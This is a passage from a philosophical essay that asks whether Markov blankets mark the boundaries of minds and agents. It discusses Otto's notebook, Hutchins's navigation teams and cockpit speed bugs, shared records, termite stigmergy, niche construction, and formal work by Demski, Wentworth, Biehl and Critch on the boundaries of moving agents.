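Much depends on the length of the run, as some invented ages show. Suppose the girl loses the region at four and lives to eighty, so she has it for 5% of her life. If Otto starts keeping notebooks at seventy and also lives to eighty, he has them for 12.5% of his. A criterion that includes only what is present for most of a lifetime, which is how one reviewer read "the long run", excludes both. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein need a run short enough for Otto's ten years with notebooks to count, but long enough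 to exclude a tool he uses once.

Perhaps Facchin should have applied the long-run criterion to the whole system rather than to each of its parts. A reviewer gave the example of a single serotonin molecule, which helps keep a system going but doesn't last as long as the system does. Facchin answers that helping a system last can't be enough to make something part of a mind. A man whose clothes are on fire may save his life by jumping into a pond, but the pond is not part of his mind.

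The orchestra example suggests a better version of the reply. One could first ask which system lasts and then what it consists of at each moment, so that the lost region and the pruned synapses count for as long as they are there. But this leaves open what the system consists of at a given moment, which is what we wanted to know about the notebook. It also means that neither side can exclude something just because its role is brief. Hohwy excluded the tiger hunter's gun for its brief use, and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein stress that Otto's use of his notebook isn't a one-off action. If a synapse can count despite being there only briefly, both sides need another reason to exclude the gun.

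### The doctor's hammer

Facchin assumes that blankets are real boundaries and asks what would follow. Bruineberg and colleagues question that assumption. They think writers on the free energy principle often establish a Pearl blanket, a property of a statistical model, and then draw conclusions that require a Friston blanket, a boundary in the world.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor strikes the knee with a small hammer, which stretches a muscle in the thigh. The stretch sends a signal to the spinal cord, and neurons there make the muscle contract, so the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can act on the same neurons, and someone else could simply push the leg. As a graph:

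doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← push from someone else

Suppose the motor command is the internal state. By Pearl's rule, its blanket consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included for the same reason that pepper was in the blanket of hay fever. If the spinal neurons fire, an observer who knows that the hammer struck has less reason to think the patient's brain sent a command. This blanket is correct for calculating probabilities, but it is a very odd boundary for the patient because it includes a hammer in the doctor's hand. The hammer also fits neither of Friston's labels. It isn't an active state, since the motor command doesn't move it, and it doesn't behave like a sensory state, since nothing in the graph runs from the hammer to the motor command.

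Making the spinal neurons the internal state doesn't help. Their blanket consists of the motor command, the hammer, the leg movement and the push from someone else. The patient's motor command and the doctor's hammer are now both parents of the spinal neurons, and nothing in the graph marks the command as the patient's own. If we still treat the neurons as an agent behind a sensory boundary, they appear to infer the doctor's intentions from the presence of the hammer. Bruineberg and colleagues think this stretches the formalism far beyond its purpose.

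What falls within a Markov blanket depends on how much detail the graph includes. An obvious objection to the graph that puts the hammer in the blanket of the motor command is that it is too crude. The hammer strikes a tendon, the muscle stretches, and only then does a signal reach the spinal cord. If the graph includes this incoming signal, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket, and the whole blanket lies within the patient's body. That result seems much more sensible, but it took an anatomist's knowledge to decide what to add, and there is no obvious place to stop adding. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Anderson's remark that some cause is always closer still, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Likewise, the page is in Otto's blanket if the graph runs straight from the page to his memory, but adding his eye to the graph puts the page outside the blanket without any change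 in Otto himself.

### From a model to a boundary

The step from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket needs several further assumptions, including that the model has the right variables at the right level of detail. Facchin gives an example from research on depression, which is correlated with divorce, unemployment and humiliation. A good statistical model might include these variables, and they might turn up in the blanket around a person's thinking. He finds it unintelligible to say that being divorced is part of the boundary of a mind.

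Researchers usually choose between models by weighing how well each fits the data against how complicated it is, so the choice depends on what data they have. Data from a brain scanner that records activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a model with a node for every neuron, so the blankets researchers can find depend partly on the instrument. They also have to decide which influences count. In Friston's simulation, the particles exert both Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, but he used only the electrochemical ones to find the blanket, and Bruineberg and colleagues say he doesn't justify this choice.

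Calling the inside an agent and the outside its environment is also an assumption. Pearl's definition applies equally to agents, reflexes and the weather. Friston adds the division of the blanket into sensory and active states, but the hammer example shows that a co-parent may fit neither group. He also assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, which he inferred in the simulation from how things looked when he stopped it.

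The most philosophical assumption is that the structure of the model is also the structure of the thing modelled. Bruineberg and colleagues highlight this assumption by distinguishing two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, somebody uses a model to find out about something else. A neuroscientist may use one to interpret a scan, and an animal's brain may use one to interpret its senses. Any blankets belong to the model, and its user is outside it. In *inference within a model*, a single graph contains both the world and the thing learning about it, and the blanket is the boundary between them. This programme could show where agents end, but the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is not evidence for it.

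Bruineberg and colleagues find two attitudes to Markov blankets in a 2019 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston. In one passage, blankets result from a system's dynamics, and living systems draw their own boundaries. In another, Ramstead and colleagues write of placing their blanket around *Homo sapiens*. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that if an investigator can place blankets wherever a question requires, they are only useful instruments. If blankets are boundaries in nature, the argument for this has to include premises about nature that the mathematics doesn't supply.

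The knee-jerk example is limited because the reflex is a single chain of events without feedback, whereas Friston's argument is about systems that keep acting on their surroundings and sensing the results. A defender of Friston could therefore refuse to apply his scheme to the reflex. But the defender would then be using some standard other than the presence of a Markov blanket to decide where the scheme applies, since the reflex has many blankets.

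### How real a blanket has to be

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues with commentaries. Some commentators defend realism, the view that blankets are actual boundaries or at least approximate them. Bruineberg and colleagues lean towards instrumentalism, the view that blankets are tools for studying a system.

One commentator argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect instrumentalism. The reply has merit. An engineer calculating how much heat a house loses has to decide whether to count the garage, but the garage walls are real either way. A good theory of agents might likewise have different boundaries for digestion, movement and memory. But this makes Otto's case less settled, because if both boundaries are real and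 a theory needn't prefer either, the reality of the wider one is no argument for counting the notebook as part of his mind.

Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) also thinks that Bruineberg and colleagues underestimate how real blankets are. He connects the question to the problem in physics of distinguishing any system from its environment, and holds that solving this problem requires a realist view of science. His defence concedes much of the criticism, however, because the realist view is a philosophical premise that has to be added to the mathematics.

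Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, reject the charge that it is a mistake to treat blankets as the boundaries of organisms. They appeal to a form of structural realism, roughly the view that a successful model gets the structure of its object right even if it is wrong about what the object is made of. A blanket in a good enough model would then correspond to a real pattern of dependence and independence. That may well be true, and it would answer the complaint that Friston confuses a map with the territory. But a good model of Otto's day contains patterns of dependence around his nervous system and also around Otto and his notebook, and both are real under structural realism.

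Drawing a sharp line between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries may be a mistake. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but treat its two sides as ends of a scale. A researcher might first use a blanket as a convenient way to divide up data, then add to her model how a cell makes its own membrane, or how an animal's body and surroundings contribute to its thinking. The more detail the model includes about mechanisms, the more reasonable it is to take it as describing a real boundary. Seth and colleagues object to calling these additions mere assumptions, because they are often part of the explanation. They think the blanket still contributes by specifying the part of the model that concerns boundaries.

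This is a sensible picture of how science proceeds, and it fits the hammer example, where adding the nerve signal made the blanket more lifelike. But a researcher can't use it to decide which details to add. Adding detail about how neurons exchange predictions and errors would make the boundary around the brain look more and more real, but adding detail about how Otto writes, checks and corrects his entries would do the same for the wider boundary that includes his notebook.

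Seth and colleagues distinguish being a model from having one, which is more useful for Otto's case. A Watt governor is a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. An observer can describe it as a model of its surroundings, and even as performing inference, but it doesn't have a model that it uses. Brains that predict their sensory input are better candidates for having models. Seth and colleagues propose that we can say a system *has* a model when saying so leads to new, testable predictions. Otto and his notebook together may well *be* a model of Manhattan in the same weak sense as the governor is a model of its surroundings. To show that they also *have* one as a single system, a supporter of the wide boundary would need a prediction that doesn't follow from saying that Otto has a model and consults a notebook.

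Another group of commentators proposes that the blankets that matter for cognition are features of how an agent represents itself and the world, not of living systems as such. They start from the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. Someone who comes home and finds the light on can infer that somebody else is in, but not if she has just switched it on herself. To tell these cases apart, she has to represent her own action as coming from outside the system she is reasoning about. According to the commentators, even rats distinguish a light or noise that signals food from one that the rats produced by pressing a button.

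Otto needs the same distinction when he uses his notebook. An address he copies in from memory gives him no additional evidence of where the museum is, but an address written by a friend does. So Otto has to keep track of which entries he made himself, and his picture of the world will include the notebook among the things he acts on. The notebook may still be part of his mind, because a person's picture of himself can leave out parts of him. People thought with their brains long before anyone knew that brains were for thinking. The proposal is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues already accept, since they allow that an agent's own model may contain Pearl blankets for the agent to use.

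The commentary that bears most directly on the notebook is Menary and Gillett's (2022) *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*. They agree with Bruineberg and colleagues' main claims, but argue that neither kind of blanket is enough to settle the extended mind debate, even once the two are separated. Pearl blankets are not enough because every set of variables in a model has one. A theory that uses Friston blankets might single out one boundary as the agent's if it added enough premises. But those premises would have to specify which system is the agent and which of its parts do its thinking, and Clark and Chalmers disagree with their critics about both.

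## Groups, shared records and altered environments

Researchers can study how a group solves a problem without first deciding which of its parts do the thinking. Hutchins (1995) did this in *Cognition in the Wild* for the team that navigates a large navy ship. He made no special claim about the kind of computation that goes on inside the people, and he could directly observe much of the information he followed, which appeared on dials and paper or was spoken over an intercom.

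### How a ship's team finds its position

On the open sea one person can do the navigating alone. In a harbour the ship needs a new position about every three minutes, and a team of up to ten takes over. Charles Bazerman (1996), in his review of the book for *Review Symposium*, describes the cycle on the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, look at three landmarks through sights fitted with a compass scale and read off the direction of each.
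2. They report the numbers over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter sets each number on a tool like a protractor and draws the matching line on the chart.
4. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it.

A navigator can then find the ship's speed from the chart with almost no arithmetic. The navigator spans two successive positions, three minutes apart, with a pair of dividers and holds the dividers against the chart's scale of yards. If the distance is 1,500 yards, dropping the last two zeros gives a speed of 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards.

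Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them before the errors left the team. Two lines would be enough to fix the position, and the third is a check, because a wrong bearing makes the triangle formed by the three lines larger. A wrong bearing may also look odd to the plotter, who has to think of it as a direction, whereas the observer may think of it only as three digits on a scale. Recruits start by taking bearings and then move on to plotting, so the person who spots a mistake has usually done the job that produced it.

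Suppose we draw a blanket around the whole team, including its instruments, log and chart. The sensory states are the light arriving from the landmarks, the echoes from the seabed and whatever drives the compass. The active states are the team's advice to the officer in charge of the ship's movements and the direction in which the observers point their sights, which affects what light comes in. The spoken reports, log entries and pencil lines are internal. The ship's true position is external, even though the team is on board.

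This list covers the navigation task but omits other things that affect the navigators, who also hear the engines, defer to rank and worry about their families. Hutchins acknowledges that the people in his system cannot be described entirely in computational terms. A blanket around the people has to include everything that reaches any of them. Influences that seem unrelated to the ship's position cannot be left out, because even a bad night's sleep can lead a navigator to take a wrong bearing.

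### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the same approach to an MD-80 airliner coming in to land. The wings are shaped for fast flight and don't produce enough lift at low speed, so the pilots extend movable panels, called slats and flaps, in stages as the plane slows. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight.

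About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, she turns to the card for 122,000 in a printed booklet. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. She puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, into place around the rim of their own airspeed dial. Later, as the needle falls towards a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting and the other pilot moves the flap handle. Neither pilot has to recall or read a number at that point.

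A fifth bug, coloured orange, marks the target speed on the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the pilots know they are within five knots of the target. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar dial told Hutchins that the specification didn't set the width of the base. The pilots had found a use for the width that the designers hadn't planned.

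Speed bugs replace the task of remembering and comparing numbers with the easier task of seeing whether two marks are close together. Hutchins rejects the usual description of them as memory aids because they do nothing to improve the pilots' memories. On his account they are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". He attributes the memory to the cockpit and not to either pilot, whereas Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook contains some of *Otto's* beliefs.

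Hutchins uses "memory" to mean that the system creates a representation inside itself, saves it, and later uses it to organise what it does. This requirement is modest enough that a cook with an egg timer also meets it. It lets him explain why cockpits rarely lose track of these speeds without implying that a cockpit has a mind. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his account falls short even as a description of the cockpit system.

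If we draw a blanket around the cockpit, the internal states include the card, the bugs, the needles, the pilots' memories and their remarks to each other. The sensory states include the air pressure that drives the needles, the signals that give the plane's weight, and the voices of air traffic controllers. The active states include the positions of the flap handle, the throttles and the control column.

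The printed card raises a difficulty that Otto's notebook didn't. A path blanket requires the inside and the outside to start out unrelated, apart from any relation that the starting blanket states explain. Otto's page started blank, but the airline's cards matched the wings of its planes before the crew came aboard. If an analyst compared flights on many types of aircraft, the cards and the wings would be correlated, and no record of what the pilots saw and did could explain why. She could avoid this by studying only one type of aircraft, or by starting the history before anyone printed the cards.

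### Blankets within blankets

At 500 feet the pilot who isn't flying calls out how far the plane is from its target speed. Her speech is one of her active states and affects the other pilot's sensory states, but for the cockpit as a whole it is internal. Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, propose that living things are nested in this way at every scale, from single cells to whole organisms and parts of their surroundings.

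Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, conclude that cognition has no fixed or essential boundary, whether at the edge of the brain, the body or a culture. They also reject the principle that researchers should give brain, body and environment equal weight, which comes from radical enactivism, a school that explains thinking through bodily activity. They point out that some phenomena need an explanation that puts the brain first.

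They also deny that a blanket cuts a mind off from the world, because the mind and the world still affect each other through perception and action. The pilots, for example, land the plane together even though neither can directly observe the other's thoughts.

All this allows a group to have a Markov blanket, but it gives no reason to think that such a group is an agent. The passengers in rows 10 to 14 of a plane, with their trays and magazines, also have a Markov blanket, but they are not an agent together.

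### What would make a group an agent

Kirchhoff and colleagues don't treat every system with a Markov blanket as autonomous. They use the term *mere* active inference for cases like two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and fall into step, where one can describe each clock as inferring the other's motion. An *adaptive* system has a model of the future, so it can select actions by their expected consequences.

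It is hard to look inside a group for such a model. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) suggest something easier to test. They start from a definition, attributed to the psychologist William James, of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. A goal in their sense can be as simple as a state that the system returns to after being disturbed, as when an axolotl regrows a lost limb.

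Their best example for groups is the newt's kidney tubule, which is normally eight to ten cells around. When experimenters produced newts with extra copies of the genome, the cells were larger and fewer of them formed the same structure. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself and left the channel in the middle, producing the usual result by a different mechanism.

To show that a group is an agent in this sense, an investigator would have to specify the state the group pursues, disturb the group, and find that it returns to that state by a route it doesn't normally take. The navigation team on the *Palau* does well on this test. When a major mechanical failure disrupted the usual procedure, the team improvised a new one and kept finding the ship's position. The team also outlasts its members, since novices continually replace experienced people who leave.

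However, everyone on the team already wanted to know the ship's position, and the navy had ordered them to find it. Their individual goals explain why they kept going, so saying that the team also had this goal adds little. The newt is more interesting because, presumably, no kidney cell represents the shape of a tubule. A group would be a more convincing agent if it kept pursuing a goal that none of its members had, or if attributing a goal to it predicted something that the members' goals did not. Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of the individuals. This seems true of a group's capacity to catch errors, which depends on who can overhear whom, but that capacity is not a goal.

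The biosphere is a hard case. *Future climates* (Rubin et al., 2020) describes it as having a Markov blanket. The internal states are the metabolic rates of living things, and the external state is solar radiation at the Earth's surface. The sensory states are ocean-driven changes in temperature, and the active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much light the planet reflects. Keeping water liquid could even count as the biosphere's goal, since the Earth has had liquid water for most of its history although the young sun was about 30% dimmer than it is now.

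But steady conditions can have other causes. Rock weathers faster in a warm climate and takes more carbon dioxide out of the air, which would tend to stabilise the temperature even on a planet without life. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be on a planet to study it if it hadn't stayed habitable. And there is only one biosphere, so investigators can't disturb several and count how many recover. At present we have a proposed Markov blanket for the biosphere but very little evidence that the biosphere is an agent.

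### One record, two writers

Nested blankets are easy to picture, but a record shared by two people is less straightforward. Ada and Ben, for example, both read and write on a calendar in their kitchen. Friston's four groups of states don't overlap, so any single partition puts the marks on the calendar in exactly one group, but we can draw more than one partition.

Assume that the calendar is the only link between the two of them. Each one's pen changes the marks, and the marks affect the light that leaves the page and reaches both pairs of eyes. Three partitions then satisfy Friston's restrictions on which states may influence which:

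| | Ada with the calendar | Ben with the calendar | Ada, Ben and the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's memory and eyes | internal | external | internal |
| Ada's pen | internal | sensory | internal |
| Marks on the calendar | internal | internal | internal |
| Light leaving the page | active | active | internal |
| Ben's pen | sensory | internal | internal |
| Ben's memory and eyes | external | internal | internal |

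The first two columns both claim the marks as internal, and neither system contains the other. When Ben writes, his pen strokes are input to the system made up of Ada and the calendar, even if Ada is asleep upstairs. When Ada writes, the same is true for Ben's system. (The light has its own row for a reason. If the graph ran straight from the marks to the other person's eyes, the marks would have to be active states, and neither person's system would have them in its interior.)

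A fourth partition leaves the calendar outside both people. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* uses this arrangement for a person and a computer. Each is part of the other's environment and can affect the other's blanket only through that environment.

Something can be part of two systems at once without contradiction, as the wall between two semi-detached houses is part of both. A problem arises when we treat the marks on a shared calendar as beliefs. Suppose Ada writes that the plumber is coming at four, and while she is out Ben crosses this out and writes five. If whatever is internal to her extended system can be her belief, she now believes that the plumber is coming at five, though nobody has told her. Clark and Chalmers's condition of past endorsement avoids this, because Ada has never consciously accepted Ben's entry. But they were unsure about that condition, and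 it distinguishes between individual entries, whereas the boundary includes the whole calendar.

Shared records also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. Say that Ada has an 80% chance of being right about which of two days the plumber is coming, and writes down her answer. Later she finds the same day written there by Ben. If he worked it out independently and is equally reliable, the probability that they are right rises to

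$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

If he only copied her entry, it is still 0.8. Ben's pen is a sensory state of Ada's extended system in both cases, so she can't tell from the partition how much evidence his entry adds. She needs to know where he got it.

The cockpit has the same weakness. Both pilots set their speed bugs from one card, so comparing the two dials can reveal a misread speed but not that the booklet was open at the wrong card. To catch that error, a pilot has to compare the weight printed on the card with the display a few inches above where the card normally sits. A group may even do better if its members share less. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and concluded that more communication is not always better.

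On the ship, a rule about who writes what prevents some of this confusion. Many people see the chart, but normally only the plotter marks a position on it. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, the team keeps no explicit record of who carried out which task, but a reading can be traced to the role that produced it.

### Termites and footpaths

A record can coordinate a group even if nobody means it as a message. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, trying to explain how termites build, introduced the word *stigmergy* for coordination through traces that agents leave in the environment and later respond to. A termite drops a pellet of soil, the growing heap makes other termites more likely to drop theirs nearby, and the heaps turn into pillars and walls without any termite directing the work. Biologists still debate how much termites respond to a scent in the fresh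 soil and how much to the shape and dampness of the surface. Slime moulds also respond to their own trails.

An invented example shows how the soil can act as a Markov blanket between two termites. Two heaps contain one pellet each. The first termite adds a pellet to one of them at random and leaves. The second termite, which never meets the first, chooses a heap with probability proportional to its size, so it picks the larger heap with probability 2/3. The two termites therefore make the same choice two times out of three, rather than half the time as they would if the heaps had no influence. But an observer who has seen the heaps just before the second termite chooses cannot predict that choice any better by learning what the first termite did, so the two choices are independent given the state of the heaps.

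This suggests that a shared trace is at least as natural a candidate for the blanket *between* agents as for the interior of any one of them. The number of sensory states each model needs also supports this. If each termite in a colony of 1,000 has its own extended system that includes the mound, the deposits of the other 999 termites become sensory states of that system, which makes 999,000 across the colony. A single boundary around the colony and its mound needs none of them. That is a good reason to model the colony as one system, but it doesn't make the colony an agent. To show that it is one, someone would have to run a test like the one the newt's kidney passes, for instance by damaging the mound in an unfamiliar way and seeing whether the colony restores it by unfamiliar means.

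People leave traces of this kind when they cut across a lawn. Each person flattens the grass a little, which makes the short cut more attractive to the next. Eventually a path forms that nobody may have planned, and a stranger can follow it without having helped to make it. The path is hard to regard as the stranger's memory, and only slightly easier to regard as anyone else's.

### When the environment adapts too

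In biology, *niche construction* is the process in which organisms change their surroundings and the changed surroundings then affect the organisms or their descendants. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) describes this process with the free energy principle. Its key idea is that the states outside a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the states inside it, just as the internal states can be described as inferring the external ones. On this description, a niche comes to fit the regular behaviour of its inhabitants much as they come to fit the niche.

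Bruineberg, who two years later was among the critics of Friston's blankets, simulated a version of this with Rietveld and colleagues in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018). Their simulated agent learned the most efficient route to a fixed destination. In some runs, the environment also changed as the agent moved through it, without the agent knowing. Where the agent and environment ended up depended on their relative inertia, meaning how readily each changed.

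Two invented equations, much simpler than the simulation, show why. Let *w* be how easy walkers expect a short cut to be and *g* how easy it really is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Walkers correct their expectation a little after each trip, and because they use the short cut more when they expect it to be easy, the ground also moves towards their expectation:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + k_w(g_t - w_t) \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t + k_g(w_t - g_t)$$

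If the two rates are positive and not too large, *w* and *g* meet at

$$\frac{k_g w_0 + k_w g_0}{k_w + k_g}$$

Suppose the walkers start with an optimistic expectation of 0.9 and the ground is at 0.1. If the walkers learn quickly (*k*w = 0.3) and the ground wears slowly (*k*g = 0.1), both values settle at 0.3, and the lawn stays fairly rough. If we swap the rates, both settle at 0.7, and there is a decent path. The mismatch between expectation and reality disappears either way, but the walkers' expectation changes more in the first case and the ground changes more in the second.

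The boundary doesn't move in either case. The equations contain two systems throughout, and only the fit between them changes. The equations are also symmetrical, so nothing but the labels shows which variable belongs to the agent. In the simulation by Bruineberg and colleagues, the agent and environment do differ, because only the agent plans where to go. But that difference was there from the start, and wearing a path into the ground didn't make the ground part of the planner.

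Constant, Clark, Kirchhoff and Friston later named their version *extended active inference*. They treat building a cognitive niche as a cognitive function for improving the organism's model of the world. "Extended" may mean that organisms improve their models partly by changing their surroundings, which is plausible and compatible with the embedded view. Or it may mean that the altered surroundings are part of the organism's cognitive system, which doesn't follow from the equations.

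Ramstead and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They write the dynamics of the niche in terms of external and blanket states, which places it outside the organism. They also say that an organism coupled to its environment can have a blanket of its own, and that the joint phenotype (the organism together with the niche it has adapted) can encode information that is as important for explaining behaviour as the information in the brain. That may well be true of the walkers and the lawn, since predicting how the path will turn out requires knowing both rates. But information can be important for explaining what a person does without being part of that person.

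The maintenance criterion that Kirchhoff and Kiverstein apply to Otto gives a reason for moving the boundary, but it moves it too far. Everyone who regularly takes the short cut helps to keep it open and gets lost less often, so the criterion threatens to make the path part of all of them. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, recommends paying less attention to individual examples of extended minds and more to the cultural ecosystems in which people think. A researcher can then study the path, its walkers and the lawn together, as an ecologist studies a pond, without deciding whether the path is part of any walker.

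## Boundaries of agents that move and change their tools

A boundary around a walker has to move with the walker. Clark's changing blankets have to do something similar, as does the boundary that Kirchhoff and Kiverstein defend in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*. But a blanket in Pearl's sense is a set of nodes, and the analyst has to choose the set without knowing what anyone will do.

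### An agent in a corridor

In 2023 Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agency, published an argument that no such set can follow an agent around. He credits it to Sam Eisenstat. The argument is about models whose nodes stand for places at particular times, and a corridor with three cells is enough to show how it works. The agent starts in the middle cell. A lamp shows left or right with equal probability, and the agent moves one cell in that direction. If M₀ is the middle cell at the start and L₁ and R₁ are the outer cells one step later, an analyst has these options:

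| Nodes inside the blanket | Lamp shows left | Lamp shows right |
|---|---|---|
| M₀ | misses the agent after it moves | misses the agent after it moves |
| M₀ and L₁ | contains exactly the agent | misses the agent, includes an empty cell |
| M₀ and R₁ | misses the agent, includes an empty cell | contains exactly the agent |
| M₀, L₁ and R₁ | includes an empty cell | includes an empty cell |

All four sets have blankets, as every set does, but none contains the agent and only the agent in both cases. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the same argument with a grasshopper that may hop either way. The problem gets worse with time. In a long corridor with a new signal at every step, the agent could be in any of *t* + 1 cells after *t* steps. A set that is certain to contain it from the start through step ten must include 66 nodes, of which the agent occupies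 only 11. For a hundred steps, the agent occupies about 2% of the set.

A fixed set works for an agent that stays still or moves on a timetable, but it fails when the agent's path depends on what it senses, as it does for nearly everything people call an agent.

Demski thinks it is a mathematical mistake to wait until the lamp has come on before drawing the blanket, because a blanket is a fact about the probabilities in a model before anyone knows the values. To someone who knows all the values, nothing is informative, so any set would count as a blanket. Giving the model one node for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent happens to be, works better, but whoever builds that model has already picked out the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it. This doesn't help people who want to find unfamiliar agents in unlabelled data, which is the aim of *unsupervised agent discovery* (2025).

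### Patterns instead of sets of variables

Biehl (2017) had reached a similar conclusion in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. In two runs, a glider may occupy different cells, or the same cells with different values. A set of variables is the same in every run, so Biehl rules out defining things like gliders in general as sets of variables, although he allows that doing so may be justified in particular cases.

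Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define an entity as a set of variables with particular values. The corridor agent that went left is therefore a different pattern from the one that went right. To define what a pattern perceives, they hold its past fixed and group its possible surroundings by their effect on what it does next. The lamp's two settings have different effects, so they are different perceptions. A pattern performs an action if another pattern could have occupied the same cells in identical surroundings and done something different next.

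By this definition, the corridor agent perceives but never acts, because it goes a different way only when the lamp is different. It would act if it chose according to its own memory while the lamp stayed the same. That seems sensible, although a purely random twitch would also count as an action. Biehl and Polani leave such cases to be excluded by the choice of entities or by a later account of goals. Their definitions require a list of which patterns are entities, so we can use them to identify input and output only after deciding whether Otto's notebook belongs to the pattern.

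### Variables computed from the state of the world

John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, replied that Demski had used too narrow a notion of a blanket. He calls a set of fixed nodes that cuts a graph in two a structural blanket. Conditional independence can hold between any random variables, and these include quantities that one has to compute from the state of the world. The temperature of the agent's skin is an example. If *x* is the agent's position after it moves, and *T*L and *T*R are the temperatures at its surface in the left and right cells, its skin temperature is

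$$b = \begin{cases} T_L & \text{if } x = \text{left} \\ T_R & \text{if } x = \text{right} \end{cases}$$

The rule is the same in every run, although the number sometimes comes from one cell and sometimes from the other.

Wentworth also thought that part of the original argument survives, because an analyst who knew which function of the world's state was the blanket would presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and the light on the skin are part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He seems right about location, but the analyst still needs a way to recognise the agent before she can write the rule for computing its blanket. A computed blanket therefore describes an agent she can already identify.

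Demski accepted Wentworth's main point and restricted his own claim to blankets that have to relate neatly to a causal model. (According to *Criticism of Markov blankets*, three other researchers had disagreed with him anyway.)

A computed variable must still make inside and outside independent. Suppose both ends of the corridor are equally warm and the agent remembers which way it went. Its memory is internal, and we can count its position in the corridor as external. Skin temperature gives no information about either, so memory and position still share one bit, for the same reason that Otto's memory and the page shared information while he looked out of the window. Adding the agent's earlier observations to the blanket removes this dependence, so an agent that moves also needs a path blanket.

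The greater problem concerns cause and effect. A causal graph lets us ask what would happen if somebody changed a single variable. But somebody could change the agent's skin temperature by shining a heat lamp on the agent, warming the whole cell or carrying the agent somewhere warmer, and the agent might respond differently in each case. If skin temperature has no place in a causal graph, it isn't clear what it would mean to call it an input. Demski points out that this matters to anyone who wants a boundary with a sensory side and an active side.

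One suggestion is to recover the causal meaning through causal abstraction. The analyst builds a small causal model of high-level variables, such as the lamp, the agent's position, its skin temperature and its next move, and a map from detailed states of the world to states of this model. The map is acceptable if changing the detailed world and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then making the matching change in the small model. Carrying the agent to a warmer cell matches a change in both position and temperature, so the map remains acceptable. But if the agent flees from a heat lamp and settles in warm air, changes that look identical in the small model have different results, and the analyst has to split skin temperature into more than one variable. This would give "input" a definite meaning for a moving agent, but the suggestion comes from a discussion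 in which nobody worked it out.

### Critch's directed blankets

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, had already defined boundaries by functions of the world's state. He wants to use them in AI safety, for instance to define what it means for an AI system to respect a person's boundary. His definition divides the world's state into an interior *V* (the "viscera"), an active boundary *A*, a passive boundary *P* and an environment *E*, which correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. Together the four parts must account for everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they don't have to be regions of space.

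The boundary may leak, and Critch measures the leak in each direction as conditional mutual information:

$$\text{infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is how much the environment helps to predict the system's next interior and actions once you know its current interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much the interior helps to predict the outside once you know everything else. "Agg" combines the values from different moments, for example by taking their average or maximum.

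Critch allows approximation because he describes the world in full detail, and some influence always bypasses the senses. For a living system, he adds that the interior and boundary must together follow a decision rule that keeps the whole arrangement going. The rule predicts the next interior and actions from the present *V*, *A* and *P* alone, so it can be exact only if infiltration is zero. A boundary crossing need not be a violation. For example, two single-celled paramecia that open up to exchange DNA are each still following their own rules.

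Leakage depends on which histories the analyst thinks possible. If the corridor's lamp always shows left, knowing what it shows adds no information, and even the fixed set of M₀ and L₁ has zero leakage. Low leakage is therefore weak evidence for a boundary unless the histories include situations in which that boundary could fail.

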